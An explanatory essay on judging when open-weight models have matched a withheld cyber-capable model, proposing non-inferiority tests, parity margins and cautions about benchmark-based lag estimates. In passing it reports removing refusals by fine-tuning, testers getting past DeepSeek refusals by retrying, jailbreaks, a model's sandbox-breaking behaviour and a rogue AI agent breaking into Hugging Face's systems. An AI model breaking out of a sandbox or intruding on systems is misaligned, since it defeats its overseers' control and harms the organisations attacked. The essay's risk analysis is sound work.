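# Deciding when open-weight AI models have caught up with a withheld model

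## Withheld models, open models and the question of when they match

Some AI companies publish their models in full, so that anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. Others keep their models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, withheld its most capable model from the general public, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI, its main rival, later restricted the strongest hacking abilities of one of its own models. Critics answered that such restrictions achieve little once a freely downloadable model can do the same things, and some claimed within weeks that open models already could. Whether they can is a question of fact, but the people arguing about it are often asking different questions.

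### What publishing the weights does

A language model computes its reply to a user's text with a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training has adjusted. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, notes in its report on widely available weights that other factors also affect performance, including the model's architecture and how its developer trained it. Still, anyone with the weights and the hardware to run them has a working copy of the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's servers and see only the output.

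Publishing a model's weights has benefits. A bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, and no company can change or retire the copy it depends on. Some kinds of safety research also need the weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, acknowledges these benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and weighs them against what the developer permanently loses.

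The first thing a developer loses by releasing a model's weights is the power to take the model back. The developer can delete the files from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, but people who have already downloaded them can pass them on. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Takedown requests can still help in some cases, since very large models tend to run in commercial data centres whose operators can receive legal demands, but they do not recover the copies already downloaded.

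The developer also loses most of its safeguards. Classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring for suspicious use, and bans on abusive accounts all require traffic to pass through the developer's servers, and a downloaded copy sends no traffic there. Other safeguards are in the weights, chiefly refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A user with the weights can often reverse that by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples that costs far less than building a model from scratch. Anyone who does this can share the altered copy with everyone else. Refusals were barely a problem in AISI's own tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

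Users also get past the safeguards on closed models with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, as NTIA acknowledges. But the developer of a closed model can repair a safeguard after it fails, block the user who broke it, or switch the model off.

### What withholding looks like in practice

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The accompanying *System Card* (2026) reported that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders can use this skill to repair flaws, and attackers can use it to exploit them. Anthropic therefore decided against general release and gave the model to a limited set of partners, who could use it only for cybersecurity work. The decision was voluntary, and the company stated that it did not follow from its Responsible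 Scaling Policy, its own rules on dangerous capabilities.

The partner scheme is called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for participants to scan their code. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company was then adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, which first had to meet its security requirements.

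Anthropic also wrote in that June announcement that before wider release it would need safeguards strong and precise enough to stop misuse of the model's hacking skills, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. This condition does not concern open models, and Anthropic mentioned rival models only as a reason to hurry. It expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and wanted defenders to be ready. AISI similarly describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare.

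With the next generation, Anthropic withheld a capability rather than a whole model. It launched the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for everyone and as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable's safeguards pass requests on certain risky topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifts some of those safeguards in Mythos. The arrangement has continued through version 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented on 9 November. Organisations now apply for Mythos through a verification programme for cybersecurity or one for the life sciences. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocks penetration testing (authorised simulated attacks), the writing of exploits, and most biology research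 tasks. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cyber requests, and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology ones.

When a tester gives the public Fable 5.2 hard cyber tasks, any task that triggers the safeguards will produce a score for Opus 4.8 instead. An open model could beat those scores and still be well short of the withheld model that vetted users have.

OpenAI has split access in a similar way. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that GPT-6 Astra meets the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its own safety framework. OpenAI defines a model at that level as one that, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human direction. OpenAI still planned to release Astra broadly, but to give the most advanced cyber features only to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's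 most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the group includes the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the companies.

In all these cases the developer keeps the weights, so it can change its mind about access. According to the announcements on Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time after the US government issued an export control directive against it. Anthropic then restored it for a set of US organisations with the government's approval, and later widened access through the verification programmes. Nobody could have controlled access in this way if the weights had already been on thousands of private machines.

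### Marginal risk, and why parity matters

The argument about open competitors rests on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. NTIA adopted the idea in its report on open weights, which counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines or from much smaller models, and greater than the risk from weights that developers have already released. NTIA was considering decisions to publish weights, but a company deciding whether to let the public use a withheld model can also estimate how much risk the release would add.

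Suppose an open-weight model appears that is as good at attacking software as Mythos Preview. An attacker could download it, remove its refusals and run it unmonitored. Withholding Mythos Preview from that attacker would then prevent very little, while honest users without an invitation would still be unable to use it. On this reasoning, the case for withholding a model weakens as open models approach its abilities and mostly disappears when they match it, a state called parity. The argument therefore depends largely on whether parity has been reached.

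Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a newsletter column on the legal affairs site Lawfare, argued in June that policy should prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer, because keeping such models from bad actors is an unwinnable fight. His main evidence is a single, rather careless hacker who broke into at least 14 companies using two older closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Uren thinks a locally run open model could now give the same help. He may well be right, but this suggests only that open models are good enough for ordinary crime, which is a smaller claim than his title makes. Uren concedes that they could not yet run fully automated campaigns, and the independent evaluation he cites found the Chinese open model Kimi 2.5 weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than those same two closed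 models, which came out months before Mythos Preview.

People had been claiming since April that open models could already match Mythos. The blogger thezvi replied in *Claude Mythos #2* that anyone who believed this should use an open model to find new flaws as serious as those Mythos had found, in similar time and on a similar budget, or at least test with identical prompts and setups that do not point towards the answer. This demand is reasonable because a flaw is much easier to find once somebody has announced where it is.

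Even a true finding of parity would not settle whether to release the withheld model. NTIA warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one, and risks that look small release by release can accumulate. The type of release also matters, because a developer can reverse a decision to open a closed model to all paying customers with monitoring in place, but cannot undo publishing its weights. An argument that justifies the first step may therefore not justify the second.

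### A moving frontier and a fixed target

The phrase "caught up" can refer to two different questions. The first is how far open models trail the best closed models of the day, which is usually measured in months. The second is whether any open model has reached one particular closed model, such as Mythos Preview as it stood in April 2026. The answer to that is yes or no, perhaps with a date.

The general lag between open and closed models may not show whether open models have matched a particular closed model. Open models could stay six months behind for years and still overtake each closed model along the way. The measured lag could also shrink while one closed model remains unmatched, because a lag can only be measured at levels that open models have already reached. AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from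 4 to 7 months earlier. It cautions against adding that lag to the announcement date of Mythos Preview, which would predict an open equivalent between August and November 2026. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came before the jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April, and AISI does not think its result predicts whether open models will repeat those jumps.

The withheld models also keep improving. On CVE Rediscovery, Anthropic's test of how many previously published vulnerabilities a model can find again, Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% and Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%. An open model that scored 80% would have passed the first and trailed the second, so its score could be used to argue either that open models had caught up or that they hadn't. The Chinese developer Z.ai announced that its GLM-5.3 had neared Mythos 5 at identifying vulnerabilities, but the Mythos line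 has since reached 5.2.

Which question matters depends on the decision. A hospital or power company planning its defences needs to know the lag so it can judge how long it has. A developer reviewing a restriction needs the fixed comparison, with the target set at the level of ability that justified the restriction. Anthropic's product page describes the danger as making models "as capable as Mythos Preview" generally available, which is a fixed level. An open model that reached that level would weaken the original reason for withholding, even if it trailed Mythos 5.2 by a wide margin. It would not weaken the separate case for withholding whatever Mythos 5.2 can do beyond that level.

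### Two ways of being wrong

A developer can declare parity too early, when open models are still meaningfully weaker than its withheld one. If it then publishes the weights, or another company publishes a stronger model on the grounds that this adds no new risk, attackers gain an ability that nobody can take away. The mistake may also go unnoticed for a while. NTIA observes that most research on what models can do looks at models already released, so evidence that would have justified holding one back might emerge only afterwards. If the developer has only opened access to a closed model, it can close access again, but it cannot undo any break-ins that happened in the meantime.

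Declaring parity too late does harm that is easier to overlook. Defenders, researchers and ordinary users go without a tool when others already have its equal. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and by early June the company had admitted just over 200 companies and governments. Anthropic itself estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Z.ai makes a similar case against the restricted model, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have strong defensive tools without depending on a few closed providers, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The company can cite Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when a rogue OpenAI agent broke into its systems. Biologists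 lose out too, since Fable's safeguards block most of their research tasks along with the dangerous ones.

Declaring parity too late does limited harm, because if an open model really equals the withheld one, defenders can download it as well. They mainly lose convenience and support, and must pay for hardware or hosting to run the open model, which may be a lot to lose for a small hospital or a volunteer software project. A late declaration can be corrected the day someone notices it, although flaws left unpatched in the meantime may already have caused damage. Declaring parity too early is therefore the worse mistake, especially when the decision is whether to publish weights. It makes sense to demand much stronger evidence of parity for publishing weights than for letting another few hundred vetted organisations use a model that its developer can still switch off.

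## Turning "caught up" into a claim that can be tested

People can argue for months about whether open models have caught up, because each side picks its own comparison. One side runs a new open model on a public hacking benchmark, and the other points to flaws that only the withheld model has found. Testers have to define parity before they see any scores, because choosing the criteria afterwards would let them reach almost any verdict. They need to specify the exact version of the withheld model, which open models may compete, which skills to test, how much effort to allow, the largest shortfall that still counts as a match, how to combine results, and how many passes are enough.

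Drug regulators have dealt with a similar question for decades. When a good treatment already exists, testing a new drug against a placebo is often unethical, so the company tries to show instead that the new drug is not much worse than the old one. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and the main American guide for companies is the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). The method carries over to AI models fairly well, but the FDA worries about approving a weak drug, whereas a false finding of parity could lead a developer to release a model stronger than anything attackers already have.

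### The two sides of the comparison

Testers need one named version of the withheld model as the reference model. "Claude Mythos" is not specific enough, since the name covers everything from Mythos Preview to version 5.2. They also have to test the version that vetted users get, not the public one.

The reference has to stay fixed. If testers accept an open model 9 points below the reference as its equal and later measure other open models against that model, one 18 points below the original reference could pass, although each comparison looked reasonable by itself.

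Testers should rerun the reference model instead of copying its published score, because small differences in setup can change a score a lot. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's reply, and the model's score on a set of school maths problems rose from 23% to 57% although its replies were identical. Only the developer, or a tester it admits, can run a withheld model, so the developer has to keep the old version running for as long as anyone may want to make the comparison.

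The simplest rule is that a single open-weight model must match the reference by itself. But attackers can fine-tune a model, give it tools, or use several models together. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning, not by what it does on release day. Concordia AI, an AI safety group, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, produced the framework jointly.

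A developer deciding whether to publish an open model is being cautious if it assumes the most capable attacker. In a parity test, the same assumption is incautious, because the more undemonstrated ability testers credit to open models, the sooner they will conclude that the withheld model adds nothing. Testers should count fine-tuned versions and combinations, but only ones that somebody has built and run on the tasks.

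A combination of models also has to run as one system. Suppose three open models each solve 50 of 70 tasks, and together they solve 62 different tasks. The combination could score 62 only if it could identify which of its three answers to each task was right. That may be easy for an exploit, since the attack either works or fails, but a novice choosing between three pieces of advice on a laboratory procedure would often have no way to tell.

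### The skills and the effort

The test should measure the skills that led the developer to withhold the model. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, notes that a model can trail the leaders on general intelligence benchmarks and still help with cyberattacks. Vanschoren recommends separate tests for each kind of risk, written with help from specialists in the field. A parity test for Mythos Preview would have to cover both finding unknown flaws and turning them into working attacks. Tse and colleagues suggest focusing most on "bottleneck" capabilities, the ones that most directly determine whether somebody can cause the harm. If many models can already find flaws but few can exploit them, exploitation is the bottleneck.

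Testers also have to decide how much effort to put into drawing out each model's abilities. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing a hypothetical attacker by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Evaluators would write these down before testing, as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. For a parity test, testers have to turn the description into settings, such as the spending limit per task, the tools, the number of attempts, and whether fine-tuning is allowed.

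A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. A model that succeeds one time in ten on every hard task scores 10% if testers average over attempts, but about 65% if they count a task as solved when any of ten attempts works. The 65% is the relevant score for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, and the 10% for one who gets a single chance before the defenders react.

Testers need to put the same serious effort into both models. If they spend weeks improving the open model's harness (the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts) but run the reference model on default settings, the measured gap will shrink for reasons unrelated to the models.

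### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

Suppose the reference model solves 60 of 70 tasks and an open model solves 56. These figures are invented for illustration. The scores are 85.7% and 80%, so the shortfall is 5.7 points. A different set of 70 tasks would have given somewhat different scores, and the standard error measures how much they would typically vary. If the two scores came from separate samples of tasks, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas:

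standard error of one score = √(score × (1 − score) / number of tasks)

standard error of the shortfall = √(0.857 × 0.143 / 70 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 70) ≈ 0.064, or 6.4 points

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. This difference is only 0.9 times its standard error, so a company could truthfully announce that it found no significant difference between the two models.

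A test this small could have missed a much larger gap. If an open model solved 12 of 20 tasks and the reference solved 17, the 25-point gap would still not be statistically significant. Smaller tests are more likely to show "no difference", so a developer who wanted that result could improve the odds by running fewer tasks. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a statistics guide for engineers and computer scientists, notes that a non-significant result is consistent both with two methods being equal and with a test too weak to tell them apart.

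The non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Testers start by assuming that the open model is worse by at least the parity margin, the largest shortfall they would still accept as a match. They declare parity only if the results rule that assumption out. In practice they work out an upper confidence bound, the largest shortfall that is still reasonably compatible with the data, and check that it lies below the margin. For a one-sided 95% bound, they add 1.645 standard errors to the observed shortfall:

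upper bound = 5.7 + 1.645 × 6.4 ≈ 16 points

With a margin of 10 points, the open model does not pass. But the result is inconclusive, because the data are also consistent with the open model being slightly better than the reference, so the testers have not shown that it is meaningfully worse.

The FDA sets a stricter standard for drugs. It normally uses the top of a two-sided 95% interval, which adds 1.96 standard errors and would put the bound at about 18 points. Testers have to choose the confidence level in advance too.

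If both models kept solving tasks at their observed rates, it would take about 420 tasks to bring the one-sided 95% bound down to 10 points. Even then, the open model would fail about half the time, because the observed shortfall in a new sample of 420 tasks would be above 5.7 points that often. Testers would need about 950 tasks to give it an 80% chance of passing. In the 70-task test, an open model has to solve at least 60 tasks when the reference solves 60, and one with exactly the same underlying ability would do so only about half the time.

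Careless testing is a bigger problem in a non-inferiority test than in an ordinary comparison. A researcher trying to show that one model is better has good reason to test precisely, since sloppiness tends to hide the difference. In a non-inferiority test, the same sloppiness makes the models look alike, which helps the claim. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the EU's drug regulator, therefore asks companies to show that their trial could have detected a difference if one existed. The best way is to include a placebo group. AI testers can similarly run an older model that everyone agrees is weaker. If both the older model and the reference score 95%, the tasks are too easy, and a high score from the open model is no evidence of parity.

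### Giving both models the same tasks

The standard error of 6.4 points assumes that each model faced its own sample of tasks. When both attempt the same tasks, an easy batch raises both scores and a hard batch lowers both, so much of the luck cancels out. The remaining uncertainty comes from tasks that only one of the models solves. In the example, the reference solves four more of these tasks than the open model, but their total number cannot be worked out from the scores alone.

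| Tasks only the reference solves | Tasks only the open model solves | Standard error (points) | Upper bound (points) | Tasks needed to bring the bound down to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 6.4 | 16 | about 420 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.5 | 13 | about 210 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.8 | 10.3 | about 80 |

The top row is what chance would produce if success by one model gave no clue about the other, so pairing gains nothing there. In the bottom row, the open model solves nothing that the reference cannot, and it still narrowly misses the 10-point margin. (With so few disagreements the formula is only approximate, and careful testers would use an exact method.)

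Results on real models suggest that pairing helps a great deal. *OpenGameEval* (2026) ran 13 models 16 times each on 84 programming tasks inside a game engine. For a typical pair of models, the smallest reliably detectable gap was 9.2 points with pairing and 18.3 without it. Since precision grows with the square root of the number of tasks, halving the gap without pairing would take about four times as many tasks. The same arithmetic applies to a non-inferiority test at the FDA's confidence level. If two models really were equal, a paired test with 84 tasks could confirm about four times in five that one was less than 10 points worse than the other.

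Part of that precision comes from the repeated attempts. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. This matters for tests of hazardous skills, where writing new tasks takes scarce experts and rerunning old ones takes only computing time. But neither repeated attempts nor a long list of similar tasks can make up for a narrow range of tasks. When Miller allowed for groups of related questions, the standard error on one reading test was three times the figure calculated as if the questions were unrelated. Seventy hacking tasks drawn from ten pieces of software may contain much less information than seventy unrelated ones. *OpenGameEval* checked for this in its own tasks and found almost no effect, so testers should measure the effect rather than assume it is present or absent.

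Pairing also shows whether two models solve the same problems, which their totals can't show. Singh compared two compressed copies of the same model (versions that store its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware) on 1,000 maths problems. Their scores differed by only 0.58 points, but roughly 9% of the problems were solved only by the first copy, and another 9% only by the second. Singh calculates that confirming the copies were within 2 points of each other would take 2,730 problems. An open model could likewise match the reference's total while failing the particular tasks that made the reference dangerous.

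The paired test requires task-by-task results for both models, which developers rarely publish. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and found that none came with a numerical margin set in advance or with the matching task-by-task results. A developer that claims parity with its own withheld model would have to give these results to an outside checker, even if it kept the tasks secret.

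### How large a shortfall to allow

The choice of margin can decide whether a result counts as a match. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested whether cheaper models could match stronger ones at turning written instructions into workflows, using a margin of 5 points either way that was fixed in advance. Its method matched GPT-5.2 within that margin but would have needed a margin of 7 to match Claude Opus 4.6, so the paper reported "near-parity" instead of a match. If the researchers had set the margin after seeing the results, they could have called both of them matches.

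A wide margin can also include differences that are plainly real. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how models did on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles and allowed a margin of 10 points. Four models' scores differed measurably between the two languages, by up to 4.8 points, but still counted as equivalent. That conclusion is sensible for puzzles, but a difference of 4.8 points might matter if the task were attacking hospitals.

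Ideally, testers would choose the largest shortfall that would leave attackers about as dangerous as before. Nobody knows how to do this yet. It isn't known how many extra break-ins a 10-point difference on a hacking test would lead to, and the same difference may mean little on some tests and a great deal on others.

The FDA's method partly avoids the problem. It uses earlier trials to make a cautious estimate of how much better the existing drug is than a placebo, then allows the new drug to lose only part of that advantage. When reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug, was tested, the existing drug had cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with 2.1 as the cautious estimate. Doctors judged that a new drug should preserve at least half the benefit, so the margin was half of 2.1, or 1.05 points.

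For AI models, an older model that attackers can already download can stand in for the placebo. Suppose it solves 42 of the 70 tasks in the example (60%). The reference model's advantage is then 25.7 points, with a cautious lower estimate of about 11.6 points. Half of that lower estimate gives a margin of 5.8 points. An open model that was really 5.7 points behind would fall just inside this margin, so no realistic number of tasks could establish parity. The margin must also be smaller than the reference model's whole advantage, because otherwise an open model no better than the old one could pass.

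This works better than picking a round number, but choosing one half is still a judgement. The European Medicines Agency objects to justifying a margin only as a fraction of the old drug's benefit, because losing a large part of a large benefit may still be unacceptable. The same objection applies when the reference model is far ahead of everything else, because half of its lead could mean a great many successful attacks.

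A margin in percentage points can mislead when the tasks are very hard. If the reference model solves 10% of them and the open model solves 1%, the shortfall is 9 points. With enough tasks, the open model would pass a test that allows a 10-point shortfall, even though it solves almost none of them. For tasks like these, testers should state the margin as a share of the reference model's score, for example by requiring the open model to solve at least 80% as many tasks.

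*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own workings, reports the smallest margin its data would support instead of setting a threshold. In the 70-task example, that margin is about 16 points, or 13 if seven tasks went one way and three the other. Publishing the figure lets a regulator and a power company each judge whether it is small enough for their purposes. But a developer that wants to release its model can also see the figure and decide that 16 points was acceptable all along, so whoever makes the release decision still has to commit to a number before seeing the result.

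The margin should depend on the decision. A margin of 10 points might do for wider vetted access, while publishing the weights needs a much smaller one. Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks required. For compressed models on MMLU, a general knowledge test, Singh puts the requirement at 962 questions for a 3-point margin, 2,164 for 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point. Testers will be tempted to choose whatever margin their budget can support. The European Medicines Agency tells drug companies not to do this, and to admit that they cannot show what they hoped to show. AI developers should follow the same advice, even though many hazardous-skill tests would be inconclusive.

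### Combining several skills

A model that is dangerous in more than one way needs more than one test, and the testers need a rule for combining the results into one answer. They could apply the margin to the average score, or require the open model to pass on each skill separately. The table shows an invented case with 500 tasks per skill, a 10-point margin and separate samples of tasks for the two models.

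| Skill | Reference model | Open model | Shortfall (points) | Upper bound (points) | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | 80% | 86% | −6 | −2 | Yes |
| Writing working exploits | 70% | 52% | 18 | 23 | No |
| Solving problems in lab procedures | 60% | 64% | −4 | 1 | Yes |
| Average of all three | 70% | 67.3% | 2.7 | 5.4 | Yes |

The open model has caught up under the averaging rule but not under the rule that every skill must pass, because it is far worse at writing exploits. Averaging lets its lead in laboratory work offset that weakness, but better laboratory advice doesn't help someone trying to break into a bank. If exploit-writing was the reason for withholding the other model, the averaging rule would lead to that model's release while the original danger remained.

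Under the strict rule, every extra skill adds another test that an equally good open model can fail by bad luck. If a model that matches the reference on every skill has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it will pass all the tests only 51% of the time with three skills and 26% with six. Raising the six-skill figure to 80% would take nearly twice as many tasks for each skill. The strict rule does not make false declarations of parity more likely, because a model that is too weak in one skill still has to pass the test for that skill.

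The strict rule therefore works best with a short list of skills. Testers can average related tasks within one skill, such as finding flaws in different kinds of software, and require a separate pass only for abilities an attacker needs. They also need to decide whether the same open model must pass everything. Different models can pass for separate dangers, because someone planning a biological attack can download one model and a hacker another. When the skills are steps in the same attack, one system should have to pass them all.

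### One pass or several

Attackers need only one good open model, so a sound finding that one open model matches a fixed reference is enough to show that open models have caught up. The finding does not expire, because nobody can recall the model. It is harder to be sure the finding is sound when many models have been tested, because one of them can appear to match by chance.

Suppose ten open models are each exactly 10 points worse than the reference, so none should pass a test with a 10-point margin. Each still has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, or about 46% if one such model is tested every month for a year. A developer looking for a reason to release could therefore keep testing new models until one passed by luck.

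The FDA normally expects more than one good trial before it accepts that a drug works. It can accept a single trial when other evidence supports the result or when the statistics are unusually strong, such as when the drug passes with a 99% interval instead of the usual 95%. Testers of AI models could similarly retest any model that passes, using fresh tasks. In the example, this lowers the chance of accepting at least one of the ten undeserving models to about 2.5%.

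A failed parity test goes out of date much faster than a passed one. A month later, someone may fine-tune the open model or build a better harness for it, without any new release from its developer. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open-weight models repeat the relevant safety tests whenever there is a material change in training data, training methods, architecture, tool use or the way they release the model. Parity testers could use a similar list and add public fine-tuned versions and new harnesses. They would need to save some unused tasks for repeat tests, since developers may by then have trained their models on the old ones.

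## General benchmarks and the lag in months

A parity test like the one above needs access to the withheld model, which only its developer can grant. Benchmark scores, which measure how well models do on a fixed set of tasks, are easier to get because many are public. Researchers have used them to estimate how far open models trail closed ones, and their estimates range from about three to ten months. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers used different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has matched another.

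### One score from many tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models all score near the top and the test stops separating them. Epoch therefore built the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where two students who sat different exams can still be compared if enough other students sat both.

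*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how fast scores rise with capability around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

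Epoch's software fits capabilities, difficulties and slopes to all the known scores at once. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The other models get a range as well as a score. In Epoch's September 2026 data, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, with a 90% range of 159.0 to 164.9.

Giving each model one number hides any unevenness in its abilities. Suppose an open model scored 72% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. The first score fits a capability of 150 and the second fits 140, so the index would report something in between. The index uses the same averaging rule as the three-skill example, but applies it to 41 tests.

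Existing scores also change, because Epoch refits the index as new results come in. In the data Epoch used in May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. By September the gap was 10.7 points. Anyone who set a parity margin in index points would also have to specify the version of the index.

### From points to months

Researchers convert a gap in points into a lag by finding when a closed model first reached the open model's score. The table gives the lag for four open models, based on scores in Epoch AI's September data.

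| Open model | Released | Points behind the best closed model that day | Months since a closed model first scored as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 3.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 10.5 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-R1 were equally far behind the closed frontier in points, but V2's lag was more than a year and R1's was about a month. The frontier had barely risen in the year after GPT-4 came out, so V2, which was slightly below the leaders in May 2024, matched a score that closed models had reached more than a year earlier. R1 came out five weeks after OpenAI's o1 had raised the frontier by 6 points in one release. R1 scored between the previous frontier and o1, so Epoch's data measure its lag from o1's release.

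Converting a gap in points into months depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). For non-reasoning models the rate was 6 points a year. A gap of 8 points is worth about 7 months at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one. If closed developers slowed down, the lag in months could grow while the gap in points shrank, and the longer lag would not mean extra safety.

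The lag also changes abruptly with each release. The day before Kimi K3 came out, the best open model was GLM-5.2, which was nearly 8 months behind. A day later, the lag was 4.4 months.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI ability, compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine how much one point is worth, so equal steps may not be equal gains in ability. A lag in months avoids this problem because it depends only on which model scored higher and when, so stretching the scale would not change it. But a number of months does not show how large the shortfall is, so testers cannot check it against a parity margin. In those months, the closed models might have improved slightly or learned to break into operating systems.

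### Why the estimates differ

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged the best closed models by an average of 7 index points, or 3.5 months, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap had sometimes closed. In 2024 Meta's open model Llama 3.1-405B rated level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that open models trailed closed ones by 4 months and 8 points. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than it, then averaged the lags. The rise from 3 to 4 months means little, given the range on the earlier estimate and the change in method.

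Epoch refits its index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counts the open model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the refits. This means the open model has caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. Non-inferiority tests exist to avoid this "no significant difference" standard, which makes the lag shorter when the scores are noisier. Epoch reports that requiring the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's would raise the average lag from 4 months to 6. A non-inferiority test with a small margin would probably raise it further.

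Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, publishes a rival index, which had reached version 5 by October 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used version 4.1 to calculate in June that the best open model, GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from early March, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60. The calculation covers only open models that beat every earlier open model, and measures each on its release day, when the lag is shortest. Epoch's average includes all the days between those releases, when the best open score doesn't change.

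The two indexes also give different results for individual models. In Epoch's September data, GLM-5.2 is 4.5 points below GPT-5.4. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, four sets of tests gave very different lags.

| Tests | Closed model at about the same level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Those that DeepSeek chose and reported | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
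| US government evaluation | GPT-5 | about 8 |
| Epoch's index, September 2026 data | GPT-5 | 8.5 |

The government evaluation comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI. CAISI (2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields, and committed to the list in advance so that it could not pick tests by their results. Two of the nine were held-out benchmarks, whose questions were not public. CAISI first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

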